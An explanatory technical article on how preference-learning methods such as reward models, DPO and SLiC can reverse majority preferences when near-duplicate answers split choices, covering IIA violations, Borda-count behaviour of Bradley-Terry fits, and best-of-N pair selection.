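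In the column for a coefficient of 1, the values never fall below 60%. For very large sets, the fitted lead approaches ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)). Tuning adds this to the base model's log odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), and the terms in q cancel, so the model writes warm messages exactly as often as people prefer them. This is a failure by the standard Xu and colleagues apply, since they describe reward-based tuning and DPO as methods meant to produce the messages people want, and here 60% of people want a warm one. Someone who wants a language model to reflect the range of opinion might still be content with the result.

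The penalty must therefore be weak, or shrink as the amount of data grows, for larger sets to make the model write the less popular kind almost every time. Whether larger sets reverse the scores doesn't depend on the penalty, because the reward model is fitted before the penalty is applied.

Reversed scores can also do damage without any tuning. Suppose a developer leaves the base model unchanged, generates 16 replies to each prompt and delivers the one with the highest score. No penalty applies here, so the developer delivers a blunt reply whenever the pool contains one, even if blunt replies score only slightly higher. If the base model writes blunt replies 20% of the time, a pool of 16 contains at least one in 97% of cases.

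## Does the reversal occur with real language models and real choosers?

In one experiment, a reward model trained on text from real language models reversed a preference in this way, but the choosers were simulated. Nobody seems to have repeated it with people. Other studies show that both people and language models often violate IIA, but a violation produces a reversal only if near-duplicates also split the choices for the kind of answer that most people like.

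### One question about Oppenheimer

Alongside their simulations, Xu and colleagues ran an experiment with a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the examples they print, both models correctly answer no. The GPT-3.5 answers tended to be short, while the GPT-4 answers added details such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project.

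GPT-4 also stood in for the choosers. For 70% of choices, on average, the researchers prompted it to imagine someone trying to learn more about the question, and for the other 30%, someone who wanted a concise answer. It then picked its preferred answer. The first prompt typically led it to pick a GPT-4 answer and the second a GPT-3.5 answer, so the setup imitates a two-group population with a 70% majority.

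The researchers made two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query offered one GPT-3.5 answer, alongside one GPT-4 answer in the first set and three in the second. They used each set to train a reward model built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, and tested that reward model on 1,000 pairs of new answers, each with one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. They averaged the results over three training runs.

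After training on pairs, the reward model agreed with the simulated chooser on about 70% of the test pairs. After training on sets of four, it agreed on fewer than 50%, which is worse than guessing.

An accuracy of 70% is about the best that any reward model could achieve here. The reward model is not told which instruction the chooser received, so its best strategy is to always score the more popular kind of answer higher. The reward model trained on pairs came close to this, since it almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. One that always scored the GPT-3.5 answer higher would agree with the chooser about 30% of the time. An accuracy below 50% therefore means that the reward model scored the GPT-3.5 answer higher in most test pairs, but not necessarily all.

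### Checking the result against the shares

Xu and colleagues report that the simulated choosers picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether the GPT-3.5 answer appeared with one GPT-4 answer or three. Under IIA, each GPT-4 answer would have kept its odds of 7 to 3 against the GPT-3.5 answer, so adding two more would have raised the figure to 87.5%. GPT-4 answers took up 75% of the places in the larger set but received only about 70% of the picks, so by the rule on shares, the GPT-3.5 kind should get the higher score.

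| Answers in every query | GPT-4 share shown | GPT-4 share chosen | Predicted lead of GPT-4 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GPT-3.5, 1 GPT-4 | 50% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 1 GPT-3.5, 3 GPT-4 | 75% | 70% | −0.25 |
| 1 GPT-3.5, 3 GPT-4 | 75% | 80% | +0.29 |
| 2 GPT-3.5, 2 GPT-4 | 50% | 70% | +0.85 |

The first two rows are the formats in the experiment, and the prediction has the right sign in both. The result depended heavily on the 70–30 split. With an 80% majority, as in the third row, the reward model would have put the answers in the right order, although the gap would have shrunk from 1.39 to 0.29. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the result, since with 800 queries it would typically shift the chosen share by only one or two percentage points.

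The loss helps explain why the reversal might be incomplete. On the four-answer queries, the correct gap of 0.85 gives an average loss of 1.486 per record, equal scores give 1.386, and the best-fitting gap of −0.25 gives 1.380. Training therefore pushes the reward model firmly away from the correct scores, but only weakly from equal scores to reversed ones. A short training run on 800 queries could easily leave some test pairs in the right order.

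The paper's closing illustration of this result contains a slip. In the example, a chooser picks a concise answer over an informative one with probability 2/5, and the paper claims that under IIA this would rise to 2/3 if there were three informative answers. It would actually fall to 2/11, because the odds of the concise answer against each informative one stay at 2 to 3, which gives 2 / (2 + 3 + 3 + 3). The 2/3 figure is correct for the reverse case. If the chooser picks the concise answer 2/5 of the time from the set of four, and each informative answer 1/5 of the time, IIA implies that the concise answer would win 2/3 of the time in a pair. The experiment also went from four options to two, since it trained the reward model on sets of four and tested it on pairs. The slip doesn't affect the experimental results.

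### Simulated choosers and a fixed mix

The experiment adds to the proofs, which assume a reward model with only two scores to set. It used an ordinary neural network that could give every answer a different score, and the network still learned the wrong order.

The experiment can't show that real choosers behave like the simulated ones, because the researchers created the two groups by writing two instructions. They report similar results on other prompts but give figures for only one. That prompt is also unusually clear-cut, since it has one correct answer and the two kinds of response differ in an obvious way that a reward model can easily detect. On a harder prompt, three GPT-4 answers might differ in accuracy or approach, and choosers would be less likely to treat them as equivalent.

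The three-to-one mix is another limitation, because moving from pairs to these sets of four changed both the number of answers and the balance between the two kinds. There was no control with two answers of each kind (last row of the table), for which the rule predicts the same lead as for pairs. If a single base model had generated the sets, their composition would have varied. By the earlier formula for F, sets of four would then reverse a 70% majority only if the base model wrote the informative kind more than about 88% of the time.

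Xu and colleagues also stopped at the reward model and didn't tune a language model on the reversed scores, so their experiment doesn't measure how far the final answers would have moved. The experiment's models date from 2023, but that probably matters less. The error comes from the softmax formula in the loss, and a newer reward model trained with the same loss would be pushed toward the same error. Newer models might behave differently as choosers, though.

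The closest later experiment is the three-option test in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, described earlier. It tuned a real language model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, and confirmed that tuning with a reversed reward model can lead a language model to the wrong answer. But the test used 2,048 simulated records, each comparing only two options.

### Do people keep the odds constant?

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people choose by elimination. They pick an aspect they care about, drop every option that lacks it, and repeat with other aspects until one option remains. Similar options tend to survive or drop out together, so a new option takes its share of choices mainly from those that resemble it. Psychologists call this the similarity effect, and it is why near-duplicates are a problem for the softmax model.

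Exploring Economics' *The Quirks of Human Decisions* summarises Tversky's tests of his elimination model on different kinds of tasks. Some were simple visual judgements with a single measure, such as the number of dots in a picture. Others asked people to choose between gambles or to pick the best college applicant on several criteria. The elimination model predicted people's choices best on the complex tasks. A conventional rational model, of the kind that normally assumes IIA, did better on the simple one.

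Choosing between chatbot replies looks more like judging applicants than counting dots, because replies differ in tone, length, detail and accuracy. If so, IIA should fail for most open-ended prompts. It might hold fairly well when everyone judges the replies by the same single measure.

Later work also looked at choices outside the laboratory. In *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016) tested IIA statistically on a variety of datasets and reported how often it failed.

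In a smaller study of whether individuals stay consistent, *Rational Choice and the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, Seidl and Traub (1996) gave 45 people a series of decisions that included phantom alternatives, which are options that should not affect the final choice. After two of these, only 38% made the same choice as when they considered the problem from scratch. That is a large effect, even though some people would change their minds anyway. However, the 38% figure doesn't directly measure the odds in a population. If equal numbers of people switch in each direction, the odds stay the same and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same scores.

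Some violations of IIA would favour the majority's kind of answer. Consumer researchers have often found an attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes the option it resembles more popular. If a query offered a good warm reply, a clumsy version of it and a blunt reply, this effect would increase the warm kind's share of the choices and make a reversal less likely. But Frederick, Lee and Baskin argue in *The Limits of Attraction* that the effect may be restricted to stylised materials. If so, developers shouldn't count on it to offset the splitting of votes between similar replies.

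*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives more direct evidence that people fall into groups with different preferences. The paper analyses human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice, using a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which assumes that each choice follows one of several rankings. The ranking with the most weight (59%) protected children and pregnant women. A second (26%) protected doctors and executives at their expense, and a third had the remaining 15%.

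These people were not simply making random errors around one shared ranking. The split also resembles the 60–40 population in the simulations, although the choices concern moral dilemmas. Because every choice is between two options, the data don't show how the same people would divide their choices if there were more options and two of them were nearly identical.

### Language models as choosers

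Developers often have a language model choose between answers in place of a person. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single model has one set of preferences, with any disagreement among its choices being only noise. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. In each of four tasks, every model compared all pairs from a set of 50 items. Two tasks had factual answers and covered the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. The other two asked which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a car should sacrifice.

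Their test relies on a property that any model with one score per item and independent noise must satisfy. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. The researchers averaged the shortfalls from this minimum over many triples and subtracted the shortfall expected from sampling noise. They repeated the calculation for each prompt wording and each order of the two items, so that neither could explain the result.

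The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. Nearly every test was statistically significant, even those with tiny effects. For practical purposes, a single ranking still describes the Qwen model's choices about cities very well.

In 9 of the 28 combinations of language model and task, one ranking had essentially all the weight in the mixture model. In the others, the effective number of rankings went up to almost five, although four of the estimates came from fits that converged poorly. Gemma 4 31B used one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes, so a developer can't assume that a language model with consistent preferences in one domain will be consistent in another.

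Some of the extra rankings reflect mistakes rather than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two rankings that together had 41% of the weight, and 41st in its dominant ranking. The softmax model can't account for correlated mistakes like this one. If a mixture of rankings also determines choices from larger sets, the odds of choosing one option over another will usually depend on the other options in the set. But Chawla and colleagues collected only pairwise choices, so they didn't test this. They also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several rankings in their data.

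### A direct test with near-duplicates

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) varied the set of options given to Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The tasks were classification tasks, such as deciding what a bank customer wants. Rajput and colleagues fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model.

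For each text, the researchers first offered the correct label and its strongest wrong rival, then added a third option and checked whether the odds between the first two changed. The most useful case for preference data is the one where the third option paraphrases the wrong label, which plays the same role as a second warm reply. The table gives average probabilities for the 547 texts on which Jev had considered both original labels plausible.

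| | Correct label | Original wrong label | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before adding the paraphrase | 66% | 34% | not offered |
| Prediction if IIA holds | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Prediction if the wrong labels only split their share | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Measured | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The correct label kept nearly all its probability, so the paraphrase took its share almost entirely from the original wording. The split between the two wordings was uneven, so Jev didn't treat them as fully equivalent. The uneven split makes no difference to a reward model with one score per kind, since only the combined share matters.

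If a developer trained such a reward model on choices made with these average probabilities, the correct label's lead would be about 1.27 when fitted to the sets of three, roughly double the 0.65 when fitted to the pairs. The order would still be right, because the paraphrase duplicated the less popular label. A reversal occurs only if near-duplicates split the more popular label's share, and Rajput and colleagues didn't paraphrase the correct label.

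The study's other results suggest that adding an option similar to the correct label may not have the opposite effect to adding one similar to the wrong label. An option that resembled the wrong label drew some probability away from it and shifted the log-odds towards the correct label by 0.10. An option that resembled the correct label had no detectable effect when it came last in the list. Both added options received only about 1% of the probability, so neither was close to a duplicate. A developer therefore can't use this study to estimate how much a second version of a popular answer would divide its support.

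The order of the list also mattered. The paraphrase shifted the log-odds between the two original labels by 0.36 when it came last and by 0.57 when it came first. Unrelated options also moved the odds slightly, although they received at most 0.1% of the probability. Simple splitting can't explain that, because an option that is almost never chosen takes almost no share from the others. Jev apparently evaluates the options together, so each score depends on the rest of the list.

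For comparison, the researchers ran the same tests on Kev-4B, a smaller model that scores each option separately before converting the scores to probabilities. Its odds between the two original labels hardly changed. Adding the paraphrase reduced the correct label's log-odds against the two wrong wordings combined by 0.56, fairly close to the 0.69 that IIA implies. The softmax model therefore describes Kev-4B well. It fits because Kev-4B scores each option separately, so it may not fit a language model that reads all the candidates in one prompt.

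A model can violate IIA badly without showing the clean split that drives the reversal, as a third system, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, did. The researchers listed the options in a prompt and compared the probabilities the model assigned to their names. One added option typically moved the log-odds by 0.7 to 1.1, far more than with Jev. But on average, the paraphrase barely shifted the log-odds between the two original labels, and the correct label lost much of its share to the two wrong wordings.

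*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) compares choices from longer lists with choices between pairs, also on classification tasks. If IIA held, the pairwise odds would determine the probability of the correct option in the full list. For the two decision models tested, the probability calculated this way differed from the measured one by an average of 9 to 23 percentage points. In 22 to 38% of the errors on longer lists, the model would have picked the correct option over each rival in a pairwise question. A developer who asks such a model to choose from a list can therefore record a loss for an answer the model would have chosen in every pair.

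## Are comparisons between only two answers safe?

A developer can avoid recording such losses by only asking people to compare two answers at a time. In the two-group model, this protects a reward model or DPO, but not methods that score an answer by its own probability. Even with an ordinary reward model, the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers people compared them with.

### When the score is a probability

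Inclusive learning aims for a language model that reflects the spread of preferences in a population. If 60% of people like warm messages and 40% like blunt ones, the model should write them in those proportions. The model scores each message by the logarithm of its probability, so it predicts that x beats y with probability P(x) / (P(x) + P(y)). Training fits these predictions to the recorded choices, subject to the usual KL penalty.

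Xu and colleagues test this in their simulated population, with 10 warm messages and a varying number of blunt ones. In a pair with one of each, 60% of people choose the warm message, so the loss is lowest when each warm message is 1.5 times as probable as each blunt one. Ten warm messages then have as much probability as 15 blunt ones, and

probability of writing a warm message = 15 / (15 + number of blunt messages).

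In sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), a record adds to the loss unless the log probability of the chosen message exceeds that of the rejected one by at least a margin, δ. In this population, raising the warm messages' lead reduces the loss on 60% of the records and increases it on 40%, so the total loss falls until the lead reaches δ and rises after that. Each warm message therefore ends up exp(δ) times as probable as each blunt one, whether the majority is 55% or 95%. The table gives the results for both methods with plenty of data. The SLiC column is calculated from the loss formula with a margin of 1.

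| Blunt messages | Warm output, inclusive learning | Warm output, SLiC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60% | 73% |
| 100 | 13% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 2.6% |

With 10 messages of each kind, inclusive learning works as it should. With 1,000 blunt messages, the language model almost never writes warm ones, even though most people prefer them and people's choices in every pair are the same as before. Xu and colleagues prove that for both methods the share of warm messages goes to zero as the number of blunt messages grows. A wider margin in SLiC only delays this.

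The KL penalty doesn't prevent it either. The base model in the simulation writes blunt messages 20% of the time, so a tuned model that writes only blunt messages has a KL divergence of ln 5, or about 1.6, from the base model, however many blunt messages there are. If the tuned model keeps a high share of warm messages, each blunt message becomes less probable as their number grows, so every record in which someone chose one adds more to the loss.

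DPO escapes because its scores are relative to the base model, which already gives each of 1,000 blunt messages a very low probability.

### A predicted drift toward long answers

Xu and colleagues expect inclusive learning and SLiC to make real language models long-winded. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, one of about ten words and one of about a thousand, and 60% of people prefer the short one. The long answer has far more equivalent wordings because it has many more places to swap a word or reorder a clause. If one word in ten had a single interchangeable synonym, the short answer would have two wordings and the long one 2^100, or about 10^30. By the formula, the tuned model would practically never give the short answer.

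This argument rests on the formula, and Xu and colleagues report no experiment testing it. The calculation also assumes that all wordings of an idea are equally probable, but real language models strongly favour some phrasings, so the effective number of wordings would be much smaller. Longer answers after tuning wouldn't confirm the prediction on their own, because the choosers may have preferred longer answers. A fair test would use prompts for which most choosers prefer the short answer and train a DPO model on the same records for comparison.

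### Three answers, compared two at a time

Comparing answers in pairs causes a different problem for reward models. Let A be the warm reply to the panicking presenter, B the blunt one, and C a clumsier version of B. Of 100 people, 51 like warmth and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 49 like bluntness and rank them B, C, A. They all see at most two replies at a time and make no mistakes.

If the dataset compares only A and B, A wins 51 to 49 and gets the higher score. C is then added, and all 100 people compare each of the three pairs.

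| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these records puts B first, 0.71 ahead of A, with C 0.80 behind A. It predicts that B beats A 67% of the time, but B actually loses to A. In the records, B and C do equally well against A, which would require equal scores, but B always beats C, which requires a large gap. No set of scores fits both facts. The lowest-loss compromise puts B too far above A and C too far below it.

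This doesn't happen in the two-group model, because people in it are indifferent between replies of the same kind. B would beat C only half the time, so its average would be 49.5% and A would stay ahead. In the example, everyone agrees that B is better than C, so B's wins over C raise its average but don't measure how it compares with A.

A bigger majority gives some protection, but less as the pool grows. Suppose the pool contains N replies: A, B, and N − 2 clumsy versions of B, with every pair compared equally often. A keeps the top score only if the share of people who prefer it is above (N − 1)/N, which is two thirds for a pool of three and 90% for a pool of ten. This is the worst case, because a reply always comes first if more than that share of people prefer it to each of the others. The two-group model gave the same bound for n, the number of options in a query. Here each comparison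 has only two replies, and the damage comes from the size of the pool.

### An election nobody called

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show that the fit follows a voting rule called the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter's first choice gets two points, their second choice gets one, and their last choice gets none. In the example, A gets 102 points, B gets 149 and C gets 49. Dividing these totals by the maximum of 200 gives the averages in the table.

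Their theorem covers any disagreement caused by hidden context, their term for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is choosing or which instructions they had. It assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, a separate score for each answer, and a small penalty on large scores. Under these assumptions, one answer scores higher than another exactly when its average win rate against the whole pool is higher.

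*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* adds an equation that makes the reason easy to see. At the lowest point of the loss, every answer x satisfies

observed average win rate of x = λ × r(x) + predicted average win rate of x,

where λ is the strength of the penalty on large scores. If B has a higher score than A, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that B does better against every opponent. Both terms on the right are then larger for B, so B's observed average must be larger too.

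Voting theorists call an answer that beats every other one in a majority vote the Condorcet winner. A is the Condorcet winner in the example, but the Borda count does not select it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), an overview of research on learned voting rules, treats this failure as a general weakness of training with Bradley-Terry losses. It also cites a reason not to take the comparison with elections too literally: a ballot has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a vast range of related texts and changes as developers collect more data.

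B may not be the wrong choice, since everybody ranks it first or second, whereas 49 people rank A last. If each person values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0, B has the higher average value, 0.745 against 0.51. But suppose the 51 people who like warmth need it badly and value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the others value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. Then A averages 5.1 and B averages 1, yet the pairwise choices are the same as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always recover the order of average values from such choices, even with unlimited data.

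Comparisons between two answers are safe when people's deviations from the average value are random, independent and distributed in the same way for every answer, and that distribution is not too unusual. The learned order then matches the order of average values. This is close to assuming that everyone shares one set of scores and makes occasional mistakes.

A small simulation shows how much ranking answers by average value can differ from ranking them by Borda count. Each answer is a number between 0 and 1. Everyone values an answer below 0.8 at its own number. Half of choosers value an answer above 0.8 at twice its number, and the rest value it at zero. The average value therefore rises steadily to 1, but an answer at 0.9 has a Borda count of only 0.5, the same as an answer that everyone values at 0.4. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count.

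Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. People chose the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half. The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

| Training data | Scored the harmful reply higher |
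| --- | --- |
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% |
| Both | 25.1% |

The reward model trained on both halves wasn't given the instruction behind each choice. A variant that learns a range of scores for each reply and judges it by the low end reduced the figure from 25.1% to 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. The experiment shows that mixing standards in pairwise data can make a reward model worse, though not that the Borda count in particular is the cause, because a rule that averaged the two standards might also have let some harmful replies through.

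The Borda count also rewards dishonest choices. In the example, the 51 people who like warmth could pretend to prefer the clumsy reply C to B. B would then win 49% of its comparisons, C 50% and A 51%, so A would come first. Labelers who wanted to influence a model could do the same.

### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

C was a worse version of B, but an equally good copy can also change the order. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* demonstrates this with the prompt "Describe Paris". The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also play the choosers. It played three types of visitor:

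- 40% ranked the topics romance, art, food.
- 30% ranked them food, romance, art.
- 30% ranked them art, food, romance.

One dataset had 1,000 pairs of descriptions, with each description's topic drawn at random from food, art and romance. The other was built the same way, with the same visitors, but added a fourth topic, restaurants, which is almost the same as food. On average, the reward model trained on the first dataset scored romance highest, while the one trained on the second scored art highest.

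The average win rates predict this. The following figures assume that every simulated visitor follows its ranking exactly, counts restaurants as food, and picks at random between two descriptions of the same topic.

| Topic | Average win rate, three topics | Average win rate with restaurants added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romance | 53% | 50% |
| Art | 50% | 55% |
| Food | 47% | 48% |

Art beats food 70% of the time, but romance beats food only 40% of the time. Adding restaurants creates more comparisons with food, which favors art over romance. The paper's proof that standard training isn't robust to near-duplicates uses a similar population, in which adding an exact copy of the third answer moves the second ahead of the first.

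The paper's remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble other answers in the dataset. The method represents each answer as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

For instance, three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-duplicate of the third answer is added at (0.9, 1), it takes over most of that answer's territory. The near-duplicate then has a weight of 0.395 and the third answer 0.025, while the other two answers keep 0.34 and 0.24. The pair's combined weight is 0.42, so it has little more influence than the third answer had alone.

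The paper proves that weighted training is robust to near-duplicates, provided no chooser's liking changes abruptly between neighbouring points. In the Paris experiment, the weighted reward models gave each topic roughly the same average score with and without restaurants, and romance still ranked first.

A developer using this method would have to decide what counts as similar and which space to measure. The researchers converted the descriptions to vectors with an OpenAI embedding model and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points in a cube, many of which don't correspond to any sensible description of Paris. A second, narrower choice of space gave similar results, but only for this one prompt. The researchers also built the population and the topics to produce the effect, and they make no claim about how common near-duplicates are in real datasets. They doubt that a language model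 asked simply to describe Paris would produce such distinct kinds of answer.

Weighting doesn't help with the earlier example of A, B and C. Suppose the clumsy reply C is so similar to B that each gets a quarter of the weight, and A gets half. B's weighted average win rate is 62% and A's is 50.5% (counting each reply as winning half the time against itself). B stays ahead unless C has less than 2% of the weight. The method is for answers that people like about equally, but everyone in the example prefers B to C.

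### One labeler per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that the method works so well in practice, even though it can miss a majority winner, because developers usually pay only one labeler to judge each pair. They prove that if exactly one person compares every pair of answers to a prompt, possibly a different person for each pair, the fitted scores put the Condorcet winner first whenever the records contain one. Under the same assumption, if the records are consistent with a complete majority ranking, the scores reproduce it.

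Their result follows from the Borda count. With one judgment per pair, every win rate is either 0 or 100%, so an answer's average depends only on how many opponents it beat. A Condorcet winner in a pool of N has the highest average because it beat all N − 1 opponents, while every other answer lost at least once. B's 100% win rate against C can no longer outweigh a narrow defeat by A, because any loss to A now gives B a 0% win rate against A.

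The example of A, B and C doesn't meet the assumption, since 100 people judged each pair. A developer could meet it by asking one randomly drawn person about each pair, but the winner in the records would then often not be the winner in the population. If a different person judges each pair:

- B beats both other replies 49% of the time and comes first.
- A beats both 26% of the time and comes first.
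- In the remaining 25% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three get the same score.

If one person judges all three pairs, A comes first 51% of the time. The theorem guarantees that training follows the recorded votes, but a single vote is weak evidence of a 51-to-49 majority.

Real reward models add a further difficulty because they score answers by features that recur across prompts. Suppose each of a thousand prompts has a warm reply, a blunt one and a clumsy blunt one, and one labeler compares each pair. A reward model that distinguishes these three kinds of reply effectively pools the votes across prompts, and the totals are again close to 51%, 51% and 100%. The blunt kind then gets the highest score, even though each prompt on its own satisfies the assumption.

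Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour under their assumption largely incidental, because it results from limited budgets. A developer who pays for several labelers per pair gets better information about each pair but loses the guarantee. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing all the judgments of a pair with one record of the majority's choice. Training then ranks answers by how many opponents they beat in a majority vote, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats two opponents, B one and C none, so A comes first.

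Using majority records discards the size of each majority, so 51 to 49 counts the same as 100 to 0. It also doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicates. Among the Paris visitors, a majority prefers romance to art, art to food, and food to romance, so each topic beats one other. Adding restaurants, a near-duplicate of food, gives art a second win and moves it ahead of romance. Weighting fixes this example, but it doesn't fix the one that majority records do.

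### What pairs recover when the model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between people's real preferences and the predicted ones, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Training therefore fits the scores that bring the Bradley-Terry model closest to people's real preferences, as measured by this weighted average.

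If people's preferences do follow a Bradley-Terry model, training with enough data recovers the correct preference for every pair that people compared, even if the dataset contains a hundred times as many comparisons of one pair as of another. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry condition holds whenever the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources. A developer can arrange this by having one model write good answers and another write bad ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the good source writes it than the bad source does. These scores reflect people's preferences only as well as the two sources do.

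When the condition fails, as it does for A, B and C, the developer's choice of pairs affects the ranking. Suppose the dataset contains 100 comparisons of A with B, split 51 to 49 in A's favor as before. If people also compare each of them with C, which nobody ranks first, A stays ahead with up to 4 comparisons each, but B is ahead with 5 or more. B leads by 0.19 with 25 comparisons each, and by the 0.71 found earlier with 100.

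## What happens when pairs are picked from a larger pool of generated answers?

Developers rarely pick pairs at random. Commonly, a language model generates N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them all, and the developer trains on the highest-scoring answer against the lowest-scoring one. Enlarging the pool past a certain size can produce a worse model, even though the best answer gets better and the worst gets worse, which would seem to make the training data clearer. This problem can appear even when a single reward model makes every judgment and each query has only two answers, so unlike the two-group reversal, it doesn't depend on people disagreeing.

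### Best against worst

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent version of the method. For each prompt, the developers sampled four answers from the model they were about to tune. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, graded most answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and the developers paired the highest-graded answer with the lowest-graded one for DPO. If several answers shared the lowest grade, they used up to two of them as rejected answers. They also discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the tuned model wouldn't just learn to prefer answers by length.

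Other developers use bigger pools. *BEACON* (2025), a paper about when to stop generating candidates, uses the best and worst of 16 answers as its baseline. Its own method starts with three answers per prompt and generates more, up to 16, only if they seem worthwhile.

Suppose the scores of a model's answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution. The best and worst scores are then on average 1.1 standard deviations apart with 2 answers, 2.3 with 5 and 5.9 with 400. Generating and scoring extra answers takes only more computing time, so a larger pool is an easy way to widen this gap.

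### Larger pools, weaker models

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how pool size affects training on best-against-worst pairs. (They are not the Xiao and colleagues who proved the result about single labelers.) They built the pairs from pools of 5 to 200 answers and used DPO to train four models from the Llama-3 and Mistral families on them. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The main measure is a win rate corrected for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

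Performance fluctuated or fell as the number of generated answers, N, grew. The table gives the corrected win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including a run with 400 answers. The values in the middle column are calculated assuming that scores are normally distributed.

| Pool size N | Average gap between best and worst, in standard deviations | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No preference tuning | – | 23.75% |
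| 5 | 2.3 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 42.98% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.01% |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the difference between N = 5 and N = 20 could easily be chance. The fall of almost five points between N = 20 and N = 400 is less likely to be. Going from 5 to 400 answers per prompt means generating 80 times as many answers, and the resulting model is about three points worse. Both models are still far better than the one they started from.

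To find out which pairs work best, Xiao and colleagues marked seven points in the distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and the points one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. These points form 21 pairs, and in each pair the higher-scoring answer was the chosen one. They trained each of the four models on each kind of pair, producing 84 tuned models.

Rejecting an answer scored two standard deviations below the mean worked better than rejecting the lowest-scoring answer. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about three points above the usual recipe with five answers. Pairs with close scores did much worse, and one kind gave only 34.63%. No kind of pair made a model worse than it was before training, so the pool size determines how much a model gains from training, at least over this range.

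These results fit the earlier table fairly well. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of N answers lies on average two standard deviations below the mean when N is about 27. The usual recipe did best at N = 20, where the rejected answer lies on average 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. At N = 400, it lies 3.0 below.

Xiao and colleagues propose keeping the best of all N answers as the chosen one, but using the worst of five random answers as the rejected one. With this change, the model kept improving as N grew. The worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the remedy doesn't reproduce the best position for the rejected answer from the other experiment. But the rejected answer no longer gets worse as the pool grows, and the gap between the two answers widens more slowly. With N = 200, the gap averages 3.9 standard deviations, about what the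 usual method gives with 24 answers. Because the remedy changes both the rejected answer and the gap, its success doesn't show whether the original problem was a rejected answer that was too bad or a gap that was too wide.

Very easy pairs soon stop teaching the model anything. In the DPO loss, each pair pushes its two answers' scores apart with a strength of 1 / (1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is how far the model being trained already scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. At a gap of 0.85 the strength is 0.30, and at a gap of 5 it is 0.007. If the rejected answer is garbled, the model quickly learns to tell it from a good one, and the pair then has almost no effect. Learning to avoid such answers also has little value, because the model produces something as bad as the worst of 400 answers only about once in 400 attempts.

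### The scores a large pool teaches

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn from such pairs if the judge that picked them never made a mistake. They begin with a simpler variant, in which the chosen answer is the best of N but the rejected answer is a new, independent sample from the base model.

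The rule from their earlier work for two independent sources therefore applies. Here the winning source is the best of N and the losing source is the base model, so

r(y) = ln(P_best(y) / P_base(y)) + a constant.

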